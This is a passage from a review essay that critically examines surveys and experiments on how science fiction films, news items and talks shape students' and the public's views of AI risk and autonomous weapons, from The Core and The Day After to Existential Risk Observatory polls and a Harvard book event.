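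In *The Core* (2003), the Earth's core has stopped rotating, and a crew of "terranauts" must travel to the centre of the planet to restart it. Scientists thought the film was absurd. In Salon's *How this laughable sci-fi flick embarrassed Hollywood into doing better science* (2023), one critic recalls an angry call from the director, who turned out to believe the science was accurate.

*The Impact of Science Fiction Film on Student Understanding of Science*, a 2006 paper by Barnett, Wagner and colleagues, compared middle-school pupils who had watched the two-hour film *The Core* once with pupils who had not seen it. Those who had seen it held several mistaken ideas about earth science that the others did not. According to Ma's summary of the study, the pupils had just completed eight weeks of lessons on astronomy and earth science. Even so, when the researchers asked about the structure of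 the Earth, most referred back to the film, sometimes on points where it was wrong.

Barnett and colleagues thought the film used its main character's authority as a scientist. Their study of a school was observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result still deserves attention because it fits the experiments by Wheeler, Green and Brock, in which readers accepted weak assertions that characters made in conversation.

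For films about AI, this suggests that the expert who explains the monster is more likely to mislead students than the monster itself. Hardly anyone will leave *The Terminator* with a theory of computer networks, but a class may well remember the confident newcomer in *Writing Doom*, or Stuart Russell's closing words in *Slaughterbots*, as the scientific part. Both films make serious arguments, but they mix what is known with what their makers expect. "Hated in the Nation" may mislead students less because, as Ma's students complained, it explains so little.

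The age and training of the audience probably matter as well. The Aalto students were adults who had just taken an AI course, and some of them used what they had learned to criticize the episode. Even so, two students wrongly objected that the bees could not have known where their victims were. The characters explain that the bees tracked people's phones, and another student described this correctly.

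Teachers can use a film's mistakes as teaching material. *Using Science Fiction Movie Scenes to Support Critical Analysis of Science* (Barnett and Kafka, 2007) describes showing future primary-school teachers scenes from *The Core* and *Red Planet* and having them criticise the science. Students in the courses described in *The Impact of Science Fiction Films on Student Interest in Science* (2010) did similar written assignments, and reported that this increased both their interest in science and their understanding of it. These reports are better evidence of interest than of understanding, since pupils who trusted *The Core* would presumably also have said that they understood the Earth better.

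A better check is to ask about particular claims. *Rocks, fossil, and cinema*, a plan for a university geoscience course, has students rate the accuracy of films' claims about the Earth at the start of the semester and again at the end. This is harder to do for AI, because nobody can yet mark predictions such as "AI will take control within ten years" as right or wrong. A quiz could still include "An AI must become conscious before it can act against its makers' wishes", which is false. After showing "Hated in the Nation", a teacher in 2019 could have asked whether real robotic bees already pollinated flowers on their own. A 2018 source quoted by Ma says that they could pollinate flowers in a laboratory, but only with a human controller.

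### Fear and distress

One of Ma's 44 students described a first reaction of "shock and fear". After a while, the student decided that the plot was not so new, because other inventions had also brought dangers that nobody foresaw. The student gave the example of the electric juicer, in which some children had lost fingers.

One student's account cannot show how common such fear is or how long it lasts. None of Ma's twelve statements was about fear, so other students may have been frightened without saying so. The volunteers also chose to watch, and people who dislike violent television could stay away. When a teacher shows *Slaughterbots* to a whole class of sixteen-year-olds, any students who would have stayed away see it too.

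A related worry is that the Calgary films may have upset some students. *Reboot* is about a lonely man with depression who has his memory erased, and 27 students described it as relatable. The researchers do not say whether this was comforting or stressful. Students watched the films alone during the pandemic, with no live class where a teacher might have noticed that someone was upset. Giving a warning beforehand and offering an alternative assignment take little effort for material of this kind.

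Fear is not always a mistake, since some of these dangers may be real. It matters more whether students fear the right thing. Another of Ma's students worried that viewers who know little about AI might believe that people are building it to destroy humanity. The student wrote that the series could serve as a warning but "should not be taken seriously", because nobody is making AI for that purpose. That is true, and reassuring about the danger Hollywood depicts, but researchers who worry about losing control of AI do not think anyone intends that outcome either. A student who recognizes that the series is unrealistic can therefore wrongly dismiss the researchers' argument too.

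### Whether discussion changes the response

These studies give some reason to think that a good discussion will correct a film's errors and calm anyone it has frightened, as many teachers assume, but they don't really test it. Salvatore and colleagues concluded from their students' answers that the films needed a follow-up discussion, online or in person. For two of the six films, between 16 and 19 students said they had not understood what they saw, and a few minutes of discussion would probably have helped them.

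Lim and colleagues came closest to comparing teaching methods. One group discussed the clips, while another heard a lecture about them. Each group had nine students, and one student in each later mentioned the films, so the study provides almost no evidence about which method works better.

Showing a film before a discussion may also help. At Aalto, students were eager to debate who is responsible for what an AI does, but Ma found that their debate in the lecture stayed shallow because they had no concrete case and had to keep making assumptions. The lecture did not use the episode, and Ma suggests showing it beforehand so that everyone can argue about the same developer, government and hacker. This seems a better use of the episode than teaching AI technology, since on average the volunteers agreed only slightly that it had helped them learn about the technology.

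A teacher could test the effect of discussion in one lesson. After the film, a randomly chosen half of the class takes a short factual quiz immediately, and the other half takes it after the discussion. If the second group does clearly better, the discussion has probably corrected some of the film's errors. If the scores are about the same, the discussion may still have helped students who were confused or upset, but the teacher will need another way to correct the errors.

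## Surveys of science fiction viewers

Far more people have seen killer robots in films or on television than have learned about them in a classroom, and some commentators think these films have made the public too afraid of AI. Ed Finn argued in the *New York Times* that stories about rogue machines dangerously influence decisions about how AI should operate. If films have this effect, people who watch a lot of science fiction should worry more about armed robots and AI than people who watch little.

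If a survey finds that pattern, the films may frighten people, people who already distrust machines may choose such films, or a third factor may lead people both to watch and to worry. Someone who works with computers, for instance, may enjoy science fiction and also know how often software fails. Showing the films to more people would spread the fear only if the films cause it.

### Carpenter's poll and the term "killer robot"

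In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter used the polling firm YouGov to ask 1,000 Americans about letting machines decide whom to kill. Carpenter's openDemocracy article *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* reports that 55 per cent opposed the idea, 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent unsure. Nearly 40 per cent of all respondents were "strongly opposed". In a separate question, 53 per cent supported the new campaign for a ban.

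Respondents also explained their answers in their own words. In the half of the comments Carpenter had sorted by then, opponents most often said that machines cannot judge a situation as well as people can, and supporters most often wanted to protect American troops. Films also came up, as when one undecided respondent wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life."

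Critics had accused the campaigners of using the phrase "killer robots" to scare people, so Carpenter tested the wording. Half the sample answered a question about "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". The question about the ban used "autonomous weapons" for one half and "killer robots" for the other. Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that the answers barely differed, and that the difference was within the margin of error. With 500 people in each group, that margin is about six percentage points, so the label probably has no large effect but could have a small one.

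One reader of the blog raised the opposite worry, that the label makes a serious subject sound like a comic book. Carpenter replied that the test was meant to check for that too. However, the test could measure only the net effect, so if the phrase frightened some people and made others laugh, the average might not change.

Carpenter also interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Conversations with campaigners had suggested that they chose the term "killer robots" mainly to interest the media, and Carpenter thought the choice had worked. Campaigners sometimes used films directly. In 2014 Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, wrote a post for its website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". But Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, attributed most of the science fiction in the debate to journalists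 and independent bloggers. People who disagreed about the weapons also joked together about science fiction, which could make their arguments less tense.

The campaigners' choice makes sense in light of the poll. A name can attract journalists, and so raise interest, without changing anyone's attitude.

### Asking about films first

In a paper for *International Studies Quarterly*, Kevin Young and Carpenter (2018) asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and the other half did so afterwards. Young and Carpenter summarised the paper on the political science website Good Authority.

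The label "killer robots" again made no significant difference. Young and Carpenter say this confirms an earlier exploratory analysis, but that analysis may well have used the same 1,000 people, so it is safer not to count the two as independent results. The order of the questions also made no significant difference across the sample as a whole.

Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. The difference was larger when the questions about films came first, but only among the most devoted fans.

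Their experiment tested whether reminding people of films changes their answers, not whether watching films does. They could vary the order of the questions, but the respondents had chosen what to watch years earlier. Suppose that 55 per cent of light viewers oppose the weapons whichever questions come first, while 65 per cent of fans oppose them when the film questions come last and 75 per cent when they come first. The reminder explains the rise from 65 to 75 per cent, because the two groups of fans otherwise differ only by chance. It cannot explain why opposition is ten points higher among fans who had no reminder than among light viewers. The films could have caused that gap, but either of the other explanations could also account for it.

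Even the effect of the reminder is hard to estimate in such a small group. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents were devoted fans, each question order would have about 50 of them, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points. Fans who had just ticked off a list of robot films could also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and adjusted their answers, which is called a demand effect.

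Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans oppose autonomous weapons mainly because of legitimate fears about the weapons themselves, and pointed out that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. This is good evidence that the campaign's language did not create the opposition, but weaker evidence about the effect of decades of films, because people often don't know where their fears came from. If *The Terminator* and its successors had already made most Americans a little warier, a list of titles would have little further effect.

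The survey recorded viewing and opinions at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Carpenter's 2013 poll also suggests other factors that could influence both. Opposition was highest among highly educated and well-informed people, and slightly higher among men than women. If well-informed men also watch more science fiction, fans would be more opposed on average even if films had not changed anyone's mind.

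Fear might also determine which stories people remember and repeat. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) pointed out that armed robots on screen vary widely and do not always rebel. Carpenter asked why the robot uprising had nevertheless become the story everyone brought up in politics, and suspected the reason was that people were already worried about autonomous killing. The variety of robots on screen also makes exposure harder to measure, since two people can watch the same amount of science fiction and see very different robots.

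### Science fiction, news and conversation

Researchers can question the same people twice to find out what comes first. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They measured support for AI with questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

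The first survey also asked what came to mind when people thought of artificial intelligence. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Regular science fiction viewers were more likely than others to mention science fiction, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. After Brewer and colleagues adjusted for other differences, people who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as those who didn't.

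Watching science fiction did not predict support for AI in March or how that support changed by the autumn. However, people who followed technology news nearly every day became more favourable to AI by about a third of a point, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with people who seldom followed it. The tone of the coverage may explain this, since 55 per cent of a sample of 114 news stories from that period presented AI as progress and 33 per cent presented it as a danger.

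Brewer and colleagues then checked whether the role of science fiction depended on people's other habits. The table shows the support for AI their statistical model predicted for the autumn.

| Other habit | Seldom watches science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
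| Talks about technology regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction viewers were more favourable to AI among people who followed technology news, but much less favourable among people who often talked about technology. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news makes Hollywood's menacing machines seem exaggerated, while friends prefer to discuss the menacing ones because they are more dramatic. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask respondents what they had talked about.

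These gaps are less impressive than they look. Adding all the combinations of habits to the model raised the share of variation in attitudes it explained from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent. The two patterns also partly offset each other. Among people who both follow technology news and talk about technology nearly every day, the published coefficients imply that watching science fiction that often is associated with support only about 0.2 points lower.

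This study does more than Young and Carpenter's to separate the three explanations. Brewer and colleagues measured viewing before the change in attitudes and adjusted for each person's earlier opinion, so later fear cannot have caused the viewing. They also adjusted for age, gender, education, income, politics, religion, trust in scientific authority, reliance on technology and total television viewing, which removes many possible third factors. However, they did not measure knowledge about AI, and they asked how often people watched science fiction but not which films.

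The main limitation is that the survey measured change over only six months. Someone who became wary of AI after seeing *The Terminator* in 1984 would probably have given the same wary answers in March and in the autumn, so the survey would have recorded no change. The results are therefore good evidence that another six months of ordinary viewing has little effect on general support for AI, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a lifetime of viewing. Brewer and colleagues recommended experiments, and other researchers have since run some, including ones that used a robot film or vignettes about autonomous weapons.

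Research on human gene editing suggests why watching science fiction and supporting AI might be unrelated overall. In *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues analysed a national survey and found that people who paid more attention to science fiction saw more risks in gene editing but also more benefits. If fans of robot films similarly have more hopes as well as more fears, a single question about whether they support AI could miss both. Fiction may not be the cause, since people who are curious about science may think more about its good and bad results.

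### People who have not seen the films

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) gives good reason to think that people who don't watch science fiction can still be exposed to it, though viewer surveys usually treat them as unexposed. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None were studying science or technology. Only 15 liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without being prompted. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Of the eight who said science fiction had not influenced them, seven had also brought it up unprompted.

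The surveys described above could miss a film's effect if non-viewers also know its plot. Suppose that knowing the plot of *The Terminator* makes people one point more worried about AI, and that people who never saw the film know the plot from jokes and memes. Viewers and non-viewers would then be equally worried, and a survey would show no link between viewing and worry even though the film had affected everyone.

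Vicsek and Pinter also asked each student to describe a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, whether or not either was likely, and asked separately what would probably happen. Students described the bad futures easily, and these often sounded like films, with machine dictatorships or wars against robots. One student simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, and many were about robots doing the housework.

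Most students did not expect the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic and six thought it was entirely unrealistic, while the typical student thought it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Many placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. The films seem to have given these students images of disaster more than predictions of it. A few students reacted against the films' negativity and became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. In the average results of a large survey, their responses would partly offset those of people the films had frightened.

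The interviews cannot show that films made bad futures easier to imagine. Disasters may just be easier to describe than contentment, and asking for a "very negative" future with robots encourages answers that resemble film plots. Both the films and the fears may also have older origins. Pintér (2026), one of the two researchers, reviewed English-language research on the subject in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* and traced stories of runaway creations back to myths such as Pandora's box. If people have feared their own inventions for thousands of years, that fear could explain both why studios make such films and why audiences worry about AI.

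Pintér's review concludes that science fiction's influence on the public depends heavily on context. It also discusses Jenny Kitzinger's argument that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, blaming it for public fears to avoid answering them. Some of the Budapest interviews suggest a related problem, since students could put off thinking about a danger by deciding it belonged to the distant future of the films.

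In the 2021–22 interviews, many students had used nothing more advanced than a voice assistant such as Siri. By the 2024–25 interviews, many had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, so they did not observe anyone changing their mind. But the shift is a reason not to assume that Brewer and colleagues' results from 2020 still hold.

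### Military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were. The mildest was analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The most extreme, a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, received the least support in every country.

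Given such broad agreement, opposition to autonomous weapons is probably not peculiar to American culture. American films could still have influenced it, since people watch them in many other countries.

Jungherr and colleagues compared several possible reasons for people's views on military AI, but not film viewing, so their results cannot show whether viewers are more opposed. The results do suggest other factors that could explain a difference between viewers and non-viewers. People who saw more benefits in AI in general were the most supportive of its military uses, followed by people with hawkish views on military force. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system. If science fiction fans are less hawkish than other people, they could oppose autonomous weapons for that reason alone. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for party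 and ideology, but not for views on military force.

People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues expected. The risk questions covered job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. One explanation the researchers offer is that some people see dangerous technology as a strategic necessity, perhaps because they do not want their own country to go without it.

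Fear of AI and opposition to its military use are therefore separate attitudes, and a study of films needs to measure both. A film about losing control of AI could make viewers more afraid of it without making them more supportive of a ban on autonomous weapons. Some might even decide that their own army needs better AI.

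## Before-and-after studies

To find out whether a film changed its viewers, researchers need to question them before they see it. That is hard with *The Terminator*, which people have come across at different times over forty years. It was much easier with *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the United States, because Americans knew weeks ahead that ABC would show it on 20 November 1983.

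### *The Day After*

The film follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman in Kansas and Missouri through the days before the attack and the radiation sickness after it. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million. ABC called the film apolitical, but the film's director told journalists that the network was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar", because officials had been saying that people could easily survive a nuclear war. Groups campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and sent out discussion guides. Defenders of nuclear deterrence warned that the film would overwhelm the public. Both sides expected it to change opinions about weapons policy.

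In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys before and after *The Day After* was shown, all on the evening of the broadcast. They also studied behaviour, using messages that people sent to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform views on armaments or nuclear war, and it did not start a new movement. The one surprising change was in favour of President Reagan, whom the director had meant to attack. Crossen and colleagues describe this as a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people support their leader when the country seems to be in danger.

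Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much more change, largely because they asked about different things. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, were less keen to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

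The two studies are compatible, because a person can become much gloomier about nuclear war without changing their mind about missiles. Support for a freeze also had little room to rise. According to Overpeck, polls in 1982 found that as many as eight in ten Americans already supported one. And because Americans had heard about the film for weeks before the broadcast, a survey that began that evening would miss any effect of the publicity.

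Neither study tested knowledge, but the closest either came to doing so was finding lower estimates of survival after the film. One defence official had claimed that a ditch covered with doors and dirt would protect people, while a congressional report doubted that such plans would work. People who became less hopeful about survival after the film had therefore probably moved closer to what the evidence supported.

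The results on action are harder to interpret. Steyaert (1985) predicted that the film would make viewers less inclined to act, because it frightened them without showing them a clear way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents did feel more helpless, but they intended to do more. Intending to act is easier than acting, however, and Crossen and colleagues saw no surge of activism. Overpeck nevertheless concludes that the film drew many people into the debate. In Lawrence, Kansas, where part of the story is set, more than 500 people came to a candlelit vigil organised by local campaigners. The film may therefore have led to action mainly where somebody had given viewers something to do.

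Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak measured also appeared among people who had not watched. Suppose the share of people who intend to join an antinuclear activity rises from 20 to 32 per cent among viewers and from 20 to 28 per cent among non-viewers. Something other than watching has evidently added 8 points, so the film itself accounts for only 4. Schofield and Pavelchak think the public controversy explains much of the change among non-viewers. If they are right, a teacher who shows a little-known film to a class should expect a change closer to 4 points than to 12.

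Other events can also change attitudes across a whole sample. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe, which gave Americans a new reason to worry. Longer trends can mislead researchers too. Powell points out in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film appeared. Anyone comparing 1982 with 1984 might have concluded that *The Day After* had reassured people.

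Surveys also give every viewer the same weight. According to Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023), Reagan saw an advance screening, found it deeply affecting and said that it had altered his beliefs about nuclear policy. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. So much else changed in the four years between the screening and the treaty that nobody can say how much the film contributed. If it did contribute, it did so by changing one viewer's mind, which a national survey would not detect.

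### News items about human extinction

The nearest equivalent studies on AI existential risk tested news items, short articles and a talk. Only the smallest study used any fiction, a single short text. The studies therefore show how people respond when told directly that AI could kill everyone, whereas a film such as *Writing Doom* conveys this through characters and a plot.

The largest of these studies is a 2023 study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to reduce existential risk by informing the public. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch adults who signed up through the survey website Prolific. Participants answered the same questions before and after watching one video or reading one article. The videos and articles included a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a 500-word explanation from the news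 site Vox and a video by the YouTube entertainer PewDiePie.

Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 per cent beforehand to 20.3 per cent afterwards. On average, the effect of videos was 4.8 percentage points larger than that of articles.

The videos and articles also differed in content, so the video result does not show that people find video more convincing than print. The CNN report did especially well, and one reader of the summary suggested that Hawking's reputation might explain this. Another replied that an article mostly about Hawking had done no better than average, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with a fluent speaker, the documentary film-maker James Barrat. Some randomised experiments avoid this problem by presenting the same content as video and as text.

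### Testing the two measures

The Observatory measured awareness in two ways. It asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, starting with the most likely. The researchers counted the item as effective for anyone who added AI to the list or moved it higher. The Observatory also asked for the probability of extinction from AI as a percentage. They counted any increase as an effect and any decrease as no effect.

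This way of counting can make a useless video look successful. Suppose a video changes nobody's mind, but viewers are guessing and give a slightly different percentage the second time. Out of 100 viewers, 40 go up by five points, 40 go down by five points and 20 repeat their first answer. The average stays the same. But the researchers would count the 40 increases as successes and group the 40 decreases with the 20 unchanged answers, so they would report that the video had raised awareness in 40 per cent of viewers.

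A reader of the summary raised much the same objection and added that a tiny increase counted as much as a huge one. The reply was that the full paper also reports the average change.

On the list of three events, the items succeeded with between 26 and 64 per cent of participants, and with 40 per cent on average. That average happens to match the invented example, but random wavering can explain only a small part of it. In the American surveys from that first round, only about 7 per cent of people named AI beforehand. If everybody had a 7 per cent chance of naming it each time, whatever they watched, about 6.5 per cent would name it the second time but not the first, which leaves about 33 points to be explained some other way.

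A person could add AI to the list without becoming more worried about it. Someone who has just watched a report about AI ending the human race has AI in mind, and asking the same question again is also likely to create a demand effect.

The rise in the average from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent is better evidence, because decreases cancel out increases. But demand effects could still contribute to it, and a few people could produce most of it. If one participant in ten jumped from 10 to 78 per cent and the rest did not move, the average would rise by the same 6.8 points. Some of the percentages may also mean very little. In a discussion of a later survey, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory explained that many people "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk from AI.

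### The follow-up study

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study with 350 Americans and seven new items. The average estimate of the likelihood of extinction rose after each item, by about 4 to 11 points. The largest rise followed a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for shutting down advanced AI development. One of the two smallest followed another *Time* article, which the Observatory's director had co-written.

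The researchers suspected that people respond more to sources they trust. More than 80 per cent of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with roughly 58 per cent for Fox News. The two Fox items did worst on the list of three events, but the Fox video raised the average percentage by about 8 points, as much as *The Economist* did. The Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while the CNN and CNBC videos argued for a pause in development, so any effect of trust cannot be separated from the effect of subject matter.

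Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up, *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, also asked about policy. The share who said that companies should pause training more advanced systems for six months rose from 24 to 39 per cent, and support for a government-imposed pause rose from 22 to 35 per cent. Support was highest after the CNN and CNBC videos, which recommended a pause. Viewers may have found the arguments convincing or repeated the answer they had just heard.

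Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by 1.5 points after the CNN video and Yudkowsky's article, but by 0.1 after the Fox article. This question was the closest either study came to measuring action, but the referendum was hypothetical, and a person who intends to vote might vote against the pause.

### How long the change lasts

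Neither study shows how long the effects lasted, because the researchers did not follow up with the participants. The first summary mentions that about half of such effects tend to persist, but that figure comes from other research. The Existential Risk Observatory had cited it in a post about newspaper opinion pieces before running either study.

The figure probably goes back to Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They ran two randomised experiments with five opinion pieces, none of them about AI, and found that the pieces shifted readers' views by about half a point on a 7-point scale. The World Economic Forum (2018) reports that the gap between readers and non-readers closed by about half in ten days and then changed little until day 30. If views on AI faded in the same way, 3.4 of the 6.8 points would remain after a month.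 Nobody has checked whether they do, and a number made up minutes after watching a video might fade faster than an opinion about a familiar policy.

The follow-up's section on change over time compares answers from different people, all given before they watched or read the material. The share who named AI among their three extinction risks rose from 6.9 per cent in December 2022 to 12.3 per cent in April 2023. The Observatory called this growth of 178 per cent, but the increase is 78 per cent, since the second figure is 178 per cent of the first.

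In later surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, the share was 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026. The organisation calls its method rough and says that some participants contradict themselves. Still, the trend is a problem for long before-and-after studies. A school that surveyed its students in December 2025 and again after a film lesson in late 2026 might find a ten-point rise that had nothing to do with the lesson.

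### A book event at Harvard

A shorter interval leaves less time for outside events to affect people's answers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard immediately before and after an hour-long event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works on science education at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the last 13 minutes were for the audience. The book contains a fictional story, but the talk summarised the book's argument.

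Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. They were asked to assume that nobody outside the companies would do much to hold development back. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered both surveys. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent.

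The median exaggerates how much the audience changed. It jumps a whole range as soon as the middle person moves to a new one, even if most people don't change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Because Kestin and Soares reported movement in both directions, readers can see that random wavering is unlikely to explain the change.

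The less people had heard about the subject before, the more likely they were to move up.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

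Nine newcomers changed their answer, and all of them moved up. If moves up and down were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 512, so the result needs an explanation other than luck. Two self-described experts changed their answer, and both moved down. The chance of that would be 1 in 4, so it may be luck.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the claim that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. But newcomers may be easier to persuade, whether the argument is good or bad. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the talk might have decided that they had known less than they thought. That would put some of the people whose views changed most into the newcomer group.

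Both researchers were on stage, and Soares was arguing for the view that the survey measured, so the audience knew which answer he would prefer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher estimates, though the polling was anonymous. They also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and take this as further evidence of real changes of belief. This is weak evidence, because a person who wanted to please the speaker could raise both answers. Greater confidence also does not show that anyone understood the subject better. The newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 on a 5-point scale, after about an hour.

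People who attend an evening lecture about human extinction are not typical. Before Soares spoke, this audience's average estimate was 50.5 per cent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the instruction about unimpeded development, averaged 16.2 per cent. Self-selection alone cannot explain why the same people gave higher answers an hour later, but it makes the result a poor guide to how a school class would respond, because students have not chosen the subject and may be less willing to listen.

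Selection also happened during the event. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left or lost interest because the talk did not convince them. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the share who moved up falls from 33 to 22 per cent, and the average rise falls from about 6.4 to 4.4 points.

### Asking only afterwards

Some researchers skip the first survey and ask people afterwards whether their views have changed. Noah Wilson did this in a pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. Each person spent about three minutes reading one of four texts about AI risk, then said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for regulation. Of the participants, 79 per cent reported more concern, and about as many reported more support for federal rules.

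Wilson concluded that it is highly feasible to influence people's views of these risks, but nobody rated their concern before reading, so Wilson had nothing to compare their answers with. Asking people how a text affected them suggests that it did, and people are not good at remembering how worried they were three minutes earlier. Friends of the researcher also had an obvious reason to report an effect.

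The pilot includes the only piece of fiction in these AI studies, a short hypothetical story in which people gradually lose control. The story produced the largest average increase in concern, ahead of a text on expert opinion, an analogy about superintelligence and an explanation of how AI can take its goals too literally. Wilson assigned the texts at random, so the comparison was fair, but with only about 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance.

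## Randomised experiments with stories and videos

There is no known randomised experiment on *Slaughterbots*, *AI 2027* or the video version of that scenario. A researcher could run one without much difficulty by recruiting a thousand people online and randomly assigning them to watch *Slaughterbots*, read an article making the same claims, or watch an unrelated film. Researchers have made similar comparisons with other materials, on subjects from care robots to satellites.

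*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on LessWrong, describes the experiment closest in subject to *AI 2027*. It had only 42 participants, all from the forum's Telegram channel. About half of them first imagined being the US president and hearing that China had made a breakthrough in AI. Everyone estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The author claims only that such scenarios may raise the estimates. With about 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers could produce a difference.

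### Does fiction change attitudes?

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, tested a whole science fiction film by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, journalists interview a man who is inventing a time machine. The films are about the same length and the students found them equally absorbing, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the robot, not from one film being better.

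Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* reported a clearer idea of how robots could help elderly people than students who had not. The difference was a full point on a 5-point scale, and it was almost as large in an online survey about 16 days later. Few of the studies described so far measured anything after the first day, so this is unusually good evidence that a film can have a lasting effect.

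However, the students rated their own understanding by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", but nobody asked them to name any. The result therefore reflects how well informed they felt, which may differ from what they knew.

The experiment found no clear evidence that the film made students more willing to use a care robot. Those who had seen it scored 0.16 points higher on a 5-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, but chance could easily produce gaps of that size. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. With 28 people in each group, it had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.75 SD or larger. That is more than twice the average of 0.32 SD that Rahmani and colleagues found for stories tested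 in laboratories.

Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots, students with a clearer idea felt that the robots fitted their principles better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But only the film was randomly assigned, so the later links are correlations, and students who already liked robots may have answered all the questions favourably. They also suggest that a clearer idea of a technology puts some people off it, which could explain why the average hardly changed.

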